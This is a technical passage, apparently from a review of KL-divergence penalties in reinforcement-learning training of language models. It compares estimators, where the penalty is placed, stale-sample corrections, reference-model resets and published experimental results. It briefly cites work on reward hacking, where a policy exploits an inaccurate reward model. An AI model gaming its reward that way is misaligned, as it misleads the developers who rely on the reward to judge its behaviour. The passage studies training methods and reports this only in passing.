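When the policy gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, k3's weight levels off at 1. With β = 0.05, the penalty can then subtract at most 0.05 from the token's advantage, however low its reference probability. A correct response in a group where half the responses are right has a normalised advantage of 1, so k3 does little to discourage a rewarded token that the reference model would almost never produce. Liu and colleagues expect this to matter most late in training, when the policy has raised many probabilities well above the reference model's.

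The weight grows very large in the opposite direction, when the policy has made a response improbable. This affects the noise more than the average, because the policy rarely samples such responses. Suppose the policy in the two-option example has moved to 99.9% A and 0.1% B. The expected gradient from k3 is 0.499, but about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain no B, and in those batches the gradient is only 0.0005. A batch with a single B has a gradient of about 5, ten times the expected value. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of k3's weight equals the chi-squared divergence between the reference model and the policy. In this example it is 249, while the variance of k2's weight is 0.05.

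This example also shows that calling k3 the weaker penalty is too simple, because the expected gradient of the reverse KL is 0.007, about a seventieth of k3's. The forward KL pulls strongly towards options that now have very little probability under the policy, but that pull affects training only when one of those options is sampled.

### From one choice to a whole response

GRPO applies k3 to each token separately. With fresh samples and an advantage A for the whole response, the weight on the score of token t depends on where the penalty sits:

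- k1 in the reward, added after normalisation: A − β · (dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T)
- k2 in the loss: A − β · dₜ
- k3 in the loss: A − β · (1 − wₜ)

The earlier three-token response, with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, shows the difference for an advantage of 1 and β = 0.1.

| Token | k1 in the reward | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
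| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Both loss terms omit the effect of a token on the divergence of later tokens. k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are therefore no longer equivalent when a trainer computes k2 token by token. The difference grows with sequence length, so the same β can give a much weaker penalty in the loss than in the reward. Tang and Munos describe the token-wise k2 loss as a partial gradient.

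Token-wise k3 also doesn't follow the gradient of the forward KL between whole responses. At each position it follows the gradient of the forward KL between the next-token distributions, but the prefixes come from the policy instead of the reference model. If the policy starts with B 10% of the time and the reference model 50%, token-wise k3 gives everything after B a weight of 0.1, while the forward KL between whole responses would give it 0.5. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between sequences.

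A two-token example shows that this expected update is not the gradient of any function. Let the parameter a control how often the policy starts with B, and let b control what it writes after B. The expected update to b is proportional to the probability of reaching B, so it changes with a, but the expected update to a depends only on the first token's probabilities and does not change with b. If both updates were derivatives of one function, the effect of a on b's update would have to equal the effect of b on a's update, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The same argument applies to token-wise k2. Shah and colleagues warn that following such updates does not guarantee stable behaviour near an optimum. With no reward, both losses still give zero expected update when the policy matches the reference model at every prefix. The difficulty arises when the penalty has to balance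 a reward.

Applying the formulas to the whole response would remove these problems in principle. Half the square of the total log-ratio has exactly the same gradient as k1 in the reward. The whole-response version of k3 has the gradient of the true forward KL, but it exponentiates the total log-ratio, so a response with a total log-ratio of −10 would have a weight of about −22,000.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) addresses this problem in diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right. Its method estimates the likelihood of a complete response, so k3 would exponentiate a difference between whole-response estimates. The method instead uses k2, which grows only with the square of that difference.

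A trainer can also avoid sampling error at each position by computing the KL between the two next-token distributions over the entire vocabulary. Differentiating this exact KL gives the correct gradient for the position, so the trainer doesn't have to choose between k1, k2 and k3. This method requires more memory, and Tang and Munos note that it still omits the effect on later tokens.

### The optimum under forward KL

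Penalising the forward KL changes which policy is best. Consider the objective E[r(y)] − β · KL(ρ ‖ π) for one prompt. Adding a little probability to response y improves it at the rate r(y) + β · ρ(y)/π(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same number c for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. Solving for the policy gives the formula that Tang and Munos report:

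π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (c − r(y))

The number c is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. It has no simple expression, but a binary search finds it quickly.

The earlier example, with one wrong answer (A) and two right answers (B and C), shows how this differs from the optimum under the reverse KL.

| Response | Reference probability | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.05 | Forward KL, β = 0.05 |
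|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.000000005 | 0.034 |
| B (right) | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.667 | 0.644 |
| C (right) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.333 | 0.322 |

At β = 0.5 the two policies are similar. At β = 0.05 the probability of the wrong answer falls almost to zero under the reverse KL, but only to 3.4% under the forward KL. Both penalties preserve the two-to-one ratio between the probabilities of the right answers.

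The forward KL sets a floor on each response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, c cannot exceed 1 + β, so every response keeps at least β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, which is 4.8% at β = 0.05. The floor equally protects rare correct answers that the reward misses and the reference model's mistakes.

Tang and Munos checked the formula in simulations with 100 options. With more samples per step, training with k3 in the loss came closer to the forward-KL optimum but stayed away from the reverse-KL optimum. The formula does not hold exactly for GRPO, which applies k3 token by token and normalises its rewards, so the floor is not guaranteed for models trained that way.

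### An error or another regulariser

Researchers agree on the derivative of k3 but disagree about its use in the loss. Tang and Munos call it a bug because the projects that use it intend to penalise the reverse KL. Liu and colleagues call it a biased first-order approximation because 1 − w is close to d only when w is close to 1. They say its weaker restraint on high-probability responses may sometimes be useful.

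Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as a design choice and derive a suitable loss for each. Their forward-KL loss has the same form as k3 but draws its samples from a frozen earlier policy, which also serves as the reference model. Differentiating this loss gives the complete gradient because the sampling distribution does not depend on the parameters being trained. In their experiments, neither direction was better on every benchmark.

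This supports the forward KL as a regulariser, but it does not justify GRPO's version. Zhang and colleagues criticise GRPO for omitting an importance weight, which corrects for sampling from an older policy. They also show that the average of k3 equals an "unnormalised" KL, which is the ordinary KL plus the difference in total probability between the two distributions. For language models both totals are one, so the added term is zero and has no gradient. The identity explains the average value of k3, but it is not a reason to differentiate k3 without the importance weight.

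The best practical argument for putting k3 in the loss is that, at every prefix the policy visits, it discourages the policy from giving very low probability to tokens that have meaningful probability under the reference model. Shah and colleagues suggest that this token-level forward KL may explain why their runs with k3 in the loss stayed stable. A developer may reasonably want such a penalty, but it is an error to train with k3 in the loss while stating the reverse-KL objective in the paper or relying on the ideal policy q that follows from that objective.

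Developers who want the reverse KL can change the gradient and still use k3 as a measurement. Yao and colleagues describe k3+, an option in the training library verl that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO, multiplies k3 by an importance ratio and differentiates the product. This restores the missing sampling part at each token, so the exploding w cancels and the weight becomes proportional to d. The report says the original formula is at its worst on tokens that the policy makes far less probable than the reference model does. Both repairs correct the gradient of each token's own divergence but still omit the token's effect on later tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, advises developers to put the penalty in the reward until training libraries adopt the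 corrected k3.

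## Stale samples and the choice of reference model

The gradients in the previous sections assume that every training step uses fresh samples from the current policy. This is rare in practice because generating long responses is slow and hardware runs most efficiently on large batches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first reasoning models, describes a typical arrangement. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, which the trainer split at random into 16 mini-batches. It took one gradient step on each, so the last step used responses sampled 15 updates earlier.

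Software adds another mismatch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that the programs that generate text and those that compute gradients are implemented differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. Agents that call tools make the delay between generating a sample and training on it longer and less predictable. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes systems in which workers keep generating with the last checkpoint they received while the learner trains on whatever samples have arrived.

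Stale samples are off-policy. The standard correction is to multiply each sample's term by the importance ratio m = π(y)/π_old(y), where π is the current policy and π_old is the policy that generated the samples. This turns an average over the old policy's samples into an average over the current policy's, because π_old(y) · m = π(y).

### How staleness affects each placement

PPO already multiplies each advantage by m, so a penalty inside the reward gets the same correction and the same clipping. One error remains. As *From Estimation to Optimization*, a blog post on Liu and colleagues' work, points out, the log-ratio stored at sampling time compares the old policy, not the current one, with the reference model. After reweighting, the average penalty is

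E[log π_old(y) − log ρ(y)] = KL(π ‖ ρ) − KL(π ‖ π_old), with y sampled from π

The penalty is too small by the distance the policy has moved since sampling. This error has no gradient at the first step, when the current policy and the sampling policy are equal, but it grows as training on the batch continues. Recomputing the log-ratio with the current policy at each step removes the error.

A penalty in the loss has the opposite problem, because the software evaluates k2 or k3 with the current policy at every step but still averages over the old policy's samples. Liu and colleagues report that implementations usually omit both the importance ratio and the clipping from this penalty.

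The earlier two-option example shows the size of these errors. The reference model chooses A and B equally often, and the current policy chooses A 90% of the time. Suppose the samples came from an older policy that chose A 80% of the time.

| Penalty | Expected gradient for A's logit |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.198 |
| k1 in the reward, log-ratio from sampling time | 0.125 |
| k1 in the reward, log-ratio recomputed | 0.198 |
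| k2 in the loss, no ratio | 0.337 |
| k3 in the loss, no ratio | 0.756 |
| k1 in the loss, no ratio | −0.100 |

The uncorrected k2 and k3 gradients are too large because the old policy chose B twice as often as the current one does, and B has the largest weights. If the old policy had chosen B only 5% of the time, k2 would have given 0.128, which is too small. Leaving out the ratio therefore makes the penalty's strength depend on which way the policy has just moved.

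k1 in the loss only added noise when the samples were fresh, but with stale samples its average gradient is no longer zero, because the score no longer averages to zero. Minimizing k1 lowers the log-probability of the old samples, which pushes the policy away from the one that generated them and, in this example, also away from the reference model. The constant 1 in k3's weight has the same effect.

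Clipping also affects the penalty differently in the two placements. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its probability has risen by 30% since sampling, past PPO's usual limit of 20%. PPO's clipped objective then gives the token no gradient, which removes the effect of both the reward and any penalty included in it. A penalty in the loss is not clipped, so it continues to pull the token's probability back towards the reference model's. That pull may be useful, but nothing limits how far it can move the probability on one batch.

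### Correcting the penalty in the loss

Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO's penalty by multiplying k3 by m and differentiating the product. The derivative of m is m · ∇log π(y), so

∇(m · k3) = m · [k3 + (1 − w)] · ∇log π(y) = m · d · ∇log π(y)

Averaged over the old samples, this is the exact gradient of the reverse KL, 0.198 in the example.

Liu and colleagues instead differentiate the penalty first, treat the resulting weight as a fixed number, and apply PPO's ratio and clipping to it. For k2 the corrected weight is m · d, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues. For k3 it is m · (1 − w). In the example this gives 0.400, the gradient of the forward KL. Adding an importance ratio to k3 can therefore produce either penalty, depending on whether the software differentiates k3 before or after the multiplication.

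Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to combine the corrected penalty with the reward. The first, which they consider more robust, is to subtract the penalty from the reward and clip the result once. The second is to clip the reward and the penalty separately, so that the reward can have a wider upper limit while the penalty stays within a narrow band.

The corrected k3 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* has the same form as Zhang and colleagues', with a separate ratio for each token. Suppose the policy gives a token one thousandth of its reference probability and half the probability it gave at sampling time. The original k3 weight is −999, while the corrected weight is 0.5 × −6.9, or about −3.5. According to the report, the original k3's large weights made updates noisy, and the noise accumulated, degraded later samples and destabilised training.

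The same report describes other fixes for stale data. When a response has a negative advantage and the policy has moved too far from the probabilities recorded at sampling, the trainer drops the response from the reward term but keeps the penalty on it. The team also found that top-p sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens, breaks the importance ratio because the sampler and the trainer choose from different sets of tokens. They therefore record which tokens the sampler excluded and exclude the same ones during training.

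Zang argues that off-policy training requires computing the KL over the whole vocabulary instead of from the sampled token. The penalty at each position then doesn't depend on which token the old policy chose, so it needs no importance ratio for that token. The prefixes still come from the old policy.

### One ratio per token or per response

A per-token ratio has the same limitation. It corrects for the choice of token at a given prefix but not for how often that prefix occurs. In the example, the old policy starts with B 20% of the time and the current policy 10%, so a penalty on the token after B gets twice the weight it should. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* states that an unbiased correction requires the product of the ratios of all tokens up to that point. If the penalty also includes later log-ratios, the correction requires the ratio for the whole response.

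These products are noisy. If the current and old policies differ by only 0.0005 nats per token, a single token's ratio has a variance of about 0.001. If the ratios are independent and have a mean of 1, the variance of their product over T tokens is 1.001^T − 1.

| Tokens in the response | Variance of the whole-response ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 8,000 | about 3,000 |

When responses are 8,000 tokens long, a few with enormous ratios would determine the gradient of the whole batch, so most trainers accept the bias of token-level ratios. Shah and colleagues say that all the configurations they study are biased once the samples are stale.

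Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that computing and clipping one ratio for the whole response is often more stable, because clipping each token separately can be too conservative. Clipping limits the variance of the whole-response ratio but introduces bias, and avoiding bias was the reason for using that ratio. In practice, both choices are therefore biased. Keeping the samples fresh reduces both the bias of token-level ratios and the variance of whole-response ratios.

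### The previous policy and the reference model

Papers use "KL penalty" for limits on two different distances, which serve different purposes. *From Estimation to Optimization* separates them by starting from trust region policy optimisation, the predecessor of PPO. That method requires KL(π_old ‖ π) to stay below a threshold on each update, so that the old samples remain informative about the new policy. PPO replaces this threshold with clipping, while the reference-model penalty limits the policy's total drift from the reference model.

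A KL limit can be almost the same as a clipping range. For a sample from the old policy, the k3 estimate of KL(π_old ‖ π) is m − 1 − log m, where m = π/π_old. Keeping this estimate below 0.02 keeps m between about 0.81 and 1.21. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) proves such an equivalence and uses the resulting bounds as a clipping range.

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change in the policy. For example, a policy that starts at the reference model, with A and B equally likely, can move far from it over many batches if each batch raises the log-odds of A by 0.1.

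| Batches | Probability of A | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.0010 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.881 | 0.0005 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.00003 | 0.65 |

Every probability ratio stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so PPO's clipping never takes effect. The KL divergences of the 50 steps sum to only about 0.025 nats, but the policy ends 0.65 nats from where it started. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step.

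*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that limiting divergence from the previous policy can matter even when a model has no pretraining knowledge to preserve. Its controlled experiments train models from scratch, without a reference model, and its GRPO baseline penalises divergence from the policy that generated the batch, with β = 0.04. When the only reward came at the end of the task, GRPO without this penalty collapsed, and its error rose during training. This result supports limiting the size of updates when a trainer reuses samples, but it is not evidence about retaining pretraining knowledge.

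Developers also set the two limits independently. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used a clipping parameter of 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so clipping affected only tokens whose probability had risen to more than 11 times what it was at sampling. The team kept a small reference-model penalty (β = 0.001) but updated the reference model during training.

### Recipes that move the reference model

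*DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained without supervised examples of reasoning, ran for 10,400 steps, so it used 26 successive reference models. According to the report, a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is an NVIDIA recipe built around such resets. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the recipe resets the reference because the accumulated divergence from a fixed one dominates the objective after a few hundred steps and stalls learning. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same group applied the recipe to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. When validation scores fell or stopped improving,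 they copied a recent policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's stored state.

Their clearest evidence comes from the first two of eight training runs. Extending the first run led to a sharp drop on a competitive-programming benchmark. The second run started from a reset with the same settings, and validation scores continued to improve. But the reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser, so this comparison cannot show which change helped.

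The small penalty coefficient, β = 0.0001, also makes the explanation less certain. *Scaling Up RL* writes the penalty as k3, whereas Liu and colleagues say that ProRL used k2. With k3, the penalty can subtract at most 0.0001 from the advantage of a token that the policy has made more probable. With k2, the log-ratio would have to reach 10,000 for the penalty to offset an advantage of 1. A weak but steady penalty could still matter once the reward gradients mostly cancel, but the coefficient alone does not suggest that the penalty dominates training.

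Zhang and colleagues update the reference either after a fixed number of steps or whenever the average divergence per token exceeds a target. The update sets the reference to the current policy, which resets the measured divergence to zero. When divergence exceeded its target, Ziegler and colleagues' controller raised β instead.

### What repeated resets converge to

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy that repeated resets of the reference model would ideally produce. The first round of training leads to a policy proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so the new policy is proportional to ρ · exp(2r/β). After i rounds, the ideal policy is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/i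 towards the original model ρ.

The earlier example with one wrong answer, A, and two right answers shows how quickly this weakens the penalty at β = 0.5.

| Round | Probability of A | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.000000005 | almost 0 | 1.20 |

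The tenth round ends at the ideal policy for β = 0.05. A developer who watched only the divergence from the current reference would see it shrink while the total divergence grew.

Real training rounds stop before reaching the ideal policy, and resets also change the path of training. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a stronger reward model in place of human judges. For a 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO with resets won 78.1% of comparisons against the reference summaries, while GRPO with a fixed reference won 62.2%. No fixed value of β matched the resets. The researchers attribute the gain to training past the point where the reward levels off, which moves the policy to a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate.

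Resets did not always help. On the same task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family did about equally well with and without them. On a general instruction-following task, a 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with an ordinary penalty. These results do not support using resets by default, but they show that a reset has effects beyond those of lowering β.

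### Anchoring to the sampling policy

Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), published in September 2026 and revised in October, moves the anchor as far as it can go. The reference for each response is the policy that generated it, so the method needs no separate reference model. The ideal policy has the same form as before, with π_old in place of ρ. Taking logarithms gives an equation for every response:

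β · log[π(y)/π_old(y)] = r(y) − c

Here c is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. KLPO adjusts the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of this equation on the sampled responses, instead of following the policy gradient.

This removes the importance ratio. The ideal policy satisfies the equation for every response, so the solution does not depend on how often the old policy produced each one, provided that it could produce them all. A response with a log-ratio of 5 would have an importance ratio of 148, but this loss uses only the log-ratio. Because the equation uses the probabilities recorded at sampling, it also accounts for differences between the generation and training software. A batch can combine responses from several old checkpoints, with π_old for each response taken from the checkpoint that produced it.

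The constant c is hard to compute exactly because it requires an average over all possible responses. KLPO treats it as a free parameter. In the token-level version, the advantage replaces the reward, and the best constant is β · KL(π_old ‖ π) between the two next-token distributions. The method then computes its gradient from the final reward, using one response per prompt and no value function. This saves a lot of time when a single agent episode takes minutes.

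The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy exactly. Zhang notes that when it cannot, the squared-error solution may differ from the policy that maximises the penalised reward, and the choice of samples then affects the result.

### What moving the anchor gives up

KLPO's penalty limits how far the policy moves from its own recent samples and contains no term for the original model. Resetting the reference model to the current policy also removes the original model from the penalty. Suppose the original model answers a factual question correctly 90% of the time, and training on mathematics lowers this to 60%. A penalty anchored to the original model is 0.31 nats at 60% and falls to zero if the policy returns to 90%. If the reference is reset at 60%, the penalty is zero there and 0.23 nats at 90%, so it discourages the policy from recovering its accuracy.

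Developers will notice the decline before a reset only if they measure the abilities affected. *Scaling Up RL* monitored mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following and one logic puzzle, all areas the model was being trained on. A loss of historical knowledge or calibration would not have shown up in those scores and would have passed into the next reference model. Developers who reset the reference can measure the accumulated drift by keeping the original model and estimating KL(π ‖ ρ) against it on a sample of responses. However, only a penalty that still refers to the original model would oppose that drift.

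## Experiments that compare the placements

The gradient calculations predict a ranking of the placements, which Shah and colleagues checked for k1 and k3. They started with a two-parameter model that generated sequences of 0s and 1s and was small enough for them to compute the exact gradient. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, the gradient had little bias with k1 in the reward and the most bias with k3 in the reward. With k1 in the loss, it was less noisy but also heavily biased. They then tested whether these errors matter in training real models.

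### Four penalties on one task

The main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on 7,500 competition-style questions from the MATH dataset. They used RLOO with fresh samples, five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. The starting model served as the reference, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
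|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β | Unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

k1 in the loss should act like no penalty plus some noise, and the runs that stayed stable did perform about as well as runs without a penalty. Shah and colleagues blame the noise for the others. But noise should do more damage as β grows, and Llama failed at 0.05 while surviving 0.1. For Qwen at 0.1 the paper contradicts itself, calling the run stable in the text and unstable in a figure caption. Chance probably played a large part in which runs failed.

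The collapse with k3 in the reward fits the theory better, because that placement omits the part of the gradient that pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Shah and colleagues tested this by restoring the missing part: they trained Qwen for 150 steps with k3 in both the reward and the loss, using β = 0.1. This run did not collapse, and it performed about as well as k1 in the reward and better than k3 in the loss alone. The best scores on mathematics came from k1 in the reward, and the best scores on other subjects came from k3 in both places. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the gradient matters more than the estimator, because k3 collapsed when it was only in the reward but not when its gradient was complete.

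The two stable placements differed in their final scores. Shah and colleagues evaluated the models on two mathematics tests, MATH500 and the harder MATH², and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Each score was an average over 32 sampled answers and three seeds. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward had these average advantages over k3 in the loss:

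| Model | Mathematics | Science subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so 19.06% would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. k1 in the reward did better on every test with both models, but the size of its advantage was much less consistent. Qwen gained mostly outside mathematics and Llama mostly within it, so the results do not show that the correct gradient is especially good for generalisation.

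Raising β lowered the scores in both stable placements. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the outputs of short programs from their inputs, or the reverse. With β = 0.1, training without a penalty worked best, and k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to hurt performance. The study therefore favors some penalties over others when samples are fresh, but gives little reason to use one.

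### Equal coefficients, unequal penalties

The gradient calculations showed that the same β gives penalties of different strengths in different placements. A difference in scores at the same β could therefore come from the kind of penalty or from how far each penalty let the policy move from the reference model.

Shah and colleagues examined the trained Qwen models to explain the gap in scores. The forward KL from the reference model was lower with k3 in the loss, as expected, because that penalty pushes it down. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, was lower with k1 in the reward. They conclude that neither measurement directly explains the gap. Both are consistent with the policy having moved further from the reference model when k1 was in the reward. That alone would favour k1 in the reward, since weaker penalties scored higher in this study.

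Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much the penalty's strength can matter. They used GRPO to train two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on about 7,300 problems, with fresh samples and eight responses per prompt. They compared training without a penalty to training with each of three penalties in the loss, all at β = 0.5. The general tests were multiple-choice questions, mostly about science.

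| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

k2 and k3 removed about half of the 7B model's improvement in mathematics and three quarters of its improvement on the general tests. Part of the general improvement was probably a matter of learning to give an answer in the required form. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, the untrained 7B model scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training without a penalty raised this to 81.7%, but with k2 or k3 it stayed near 30%. Staying close to the reference model also meant keeping its bad habits.

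The k2 policy stayed closer to the reference model than the k3 policy did, and its reward varied less during training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that k2 makes optimisation more stable. But the k2 penalty may simply be stronger at the same β, and a policy that moves less is less likely to become unstable. A fair test would lower β for k2 until both policies diverged equally from the reference model, then compare their scores.

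Their 7B run with k1 in the loss also shows why similar scores can be misleading. It ended with almost the same mathematics scores as the unpenalised run, but its divergence from the reference model, which had matched that run's at first, jumped above it late in training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs*, whose method scores whole responses, describes a more extreme case in which runs with k1 in the loss produced gradients that grew out of control and an estimated KL far below zero, even though the true KL can never be negative. Runs with k2 stayed smooth, while those with k3 were prone to instability.

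Tang and Munos trained Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH training questions and, unlike the other studies, plotted training reward against the policy's divergence from the reference model. This shows how much reward the policy earns under each penalty at a given divergence, whatever the penalty's coefficient. k1 in the loss did worst because it does nothing to limit divergence. k3 in the loss and the correct gradient, both at β = 0.001, gave nearly the same curve. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy had stayed close enough to the reference model for the forward and reverse KL to be almost interchangeable.

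This seems to conflict with the 15.94% advantage that Shah and colleagues found for the same Llama model on the same training questions. They used a β at least 50 times larger, however, so the penalty influenced the result much more, and they compared final scores without matching the policies' divergence from the reference model. If the correct gradient and k3 differ mainly in how close they keep the policy to the reference model at a given β, the two findings could both be right. But Tang and Munos measured only training reward, so their curves do not show whether two policies with equal reward and equal divergence would do equally well on new subjects.

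The choice of gradient mattered much more when the two models started far apart. In a second experiment, Tang and Munos used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the reference and trained the 8B model to imitate it by minimising the reverse KL, with no other reward. Token-level k3 made little progress. The token-level version of the correct gradient, which is also what k2 gives, steadily reduced the divergence. Including each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. Removing noise from this full gradient worked better still, whether by subtracting the average penalty of the other responses or by dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens.

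This experiment isolates the penalty well, but it favours the correct gradient by design because it measures success by the reverse KL, which k3 in the loss does not minimise. It also provides little evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model. Tang and Munos expect the choice to matter more in long runs that let the policy move far from the reference model. Shah and colleagues' main runs lasted 250 steps and Liu and colleagues' curves cover about 200, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so neither study tests that expectation.

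### Samples from older policies

Stale samples bias all four placements, so Shah and colleagues compared them by experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Generation and training ran at the same time, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. A higher level lets the policy that generates the responses lag further behind the one being trained. They used Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, up to 4,096 tokens per response and β = 0.005.

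k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty. k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward did not. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every final test. The benefit of having a penalty is much clearer here than in the runs with fresh samples, even though β was only a tenth of the smallest value used there.

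The researchers also tested milder staleness by splitting each batch of 1,024 into mini-batches of 256. Training remained stable with k1 in the reward, but with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward it was less stable than with fresh samples.

These runs do not show that the anchor has to be the original model. Shah and colleagues did not test a penalty towards the policy that generated the samples, which was enough to prevent collapse in *Target Policy Optimization*. Their result may come from limiting drift in general. If so, a method such as KLPO might provide the same stability.

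### Adding the penalty after normalisation

Yao and colleagues compared four versions of GRPO on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. One version had no penalty, one had a penalty in the loss, one had a penalty in the reward before group normalisation, and one added FRPO's future log-ratios after normalisation. The largest model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Training used about 12,000 mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and up to 8,192 tokens per response.

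The version with the penalty in the reward collapsed at all three sizes. The other versions had the following pass@16 scores, which give the percentage chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

| Model and penalty | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, none | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | **48.6** |
| 1.7B, loss | 77.1 | **27.2** | 18.3 | **81.6** | 54.9 | 46.4 |
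| 1.7B, FRPO | **85.3** | 27.0 | **20.3** | 74.5 | **59.1** | 47.2 |
| 4B, none | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| 4B, loss | 91.1 | **46.5** | **50.9** | 90.1 | **72.5** | **58.6** |
| 4B, FRPO | **92.9** | 41.1 | 42.2 | **92.4** | 72.2 | **58.6** |
| 30B, none | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| 30B, loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 | 89.1 | 62.9 | 55.5 |
| 30B, FRPO | **96.1** | **63.9** | **45.2** | **94.3** | **77.7** | **58.7** |

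FRPO scored highest on every test for the 30B model, by almost 18 points on AIME25. For the 4B model, it scored lower than the penalty in the loss on both AIME competitions, by 5 and 9 points, and very slightly lower on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. Results for the 1.7B model were mixed. FRPO compares less favourably on average accuracy over the 16 answers. By that measure, the penalty in the loss beat FRPO on all six tests for the 4B model, and training without a penalty beat it on MinervaMath for the 30B model.

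The results for the ordinary penalty are just as uneven. Adding it to the loss raised all six of the 4B model's scores, including gains of about 17 points on both AIME24 and AIME25, but lowered all six of the 30B model's. The theory does not predict this reversal. The paper reports one result per setting, and its standard deviations come from resampling each trained model's answers, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

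The 30B result is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the corrected gradient may not be the only cause. Yao and colleagues list β = 0.01 for FRPO and no value for the other penalties, so the penalties may differ in strength. They also found that models trained with FRPO tend to write longer responses, which could help on hard problems regardless of why they are longer.

### Why the penalty in the reward won one comparison and collapsed in another

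Putting the penalty in the reward produced the best models in Shah and colleagues' experiments but ruined every model in Yao and colleagues'. The most likely explanation is that Yao and colleagues used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while Shah and colleagues used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which do not.

In the earlier group of four correct answers, with β = 0.1, RLOO gives the first answer an advantage of 0.04, compared with 1.34 under group normalisation.

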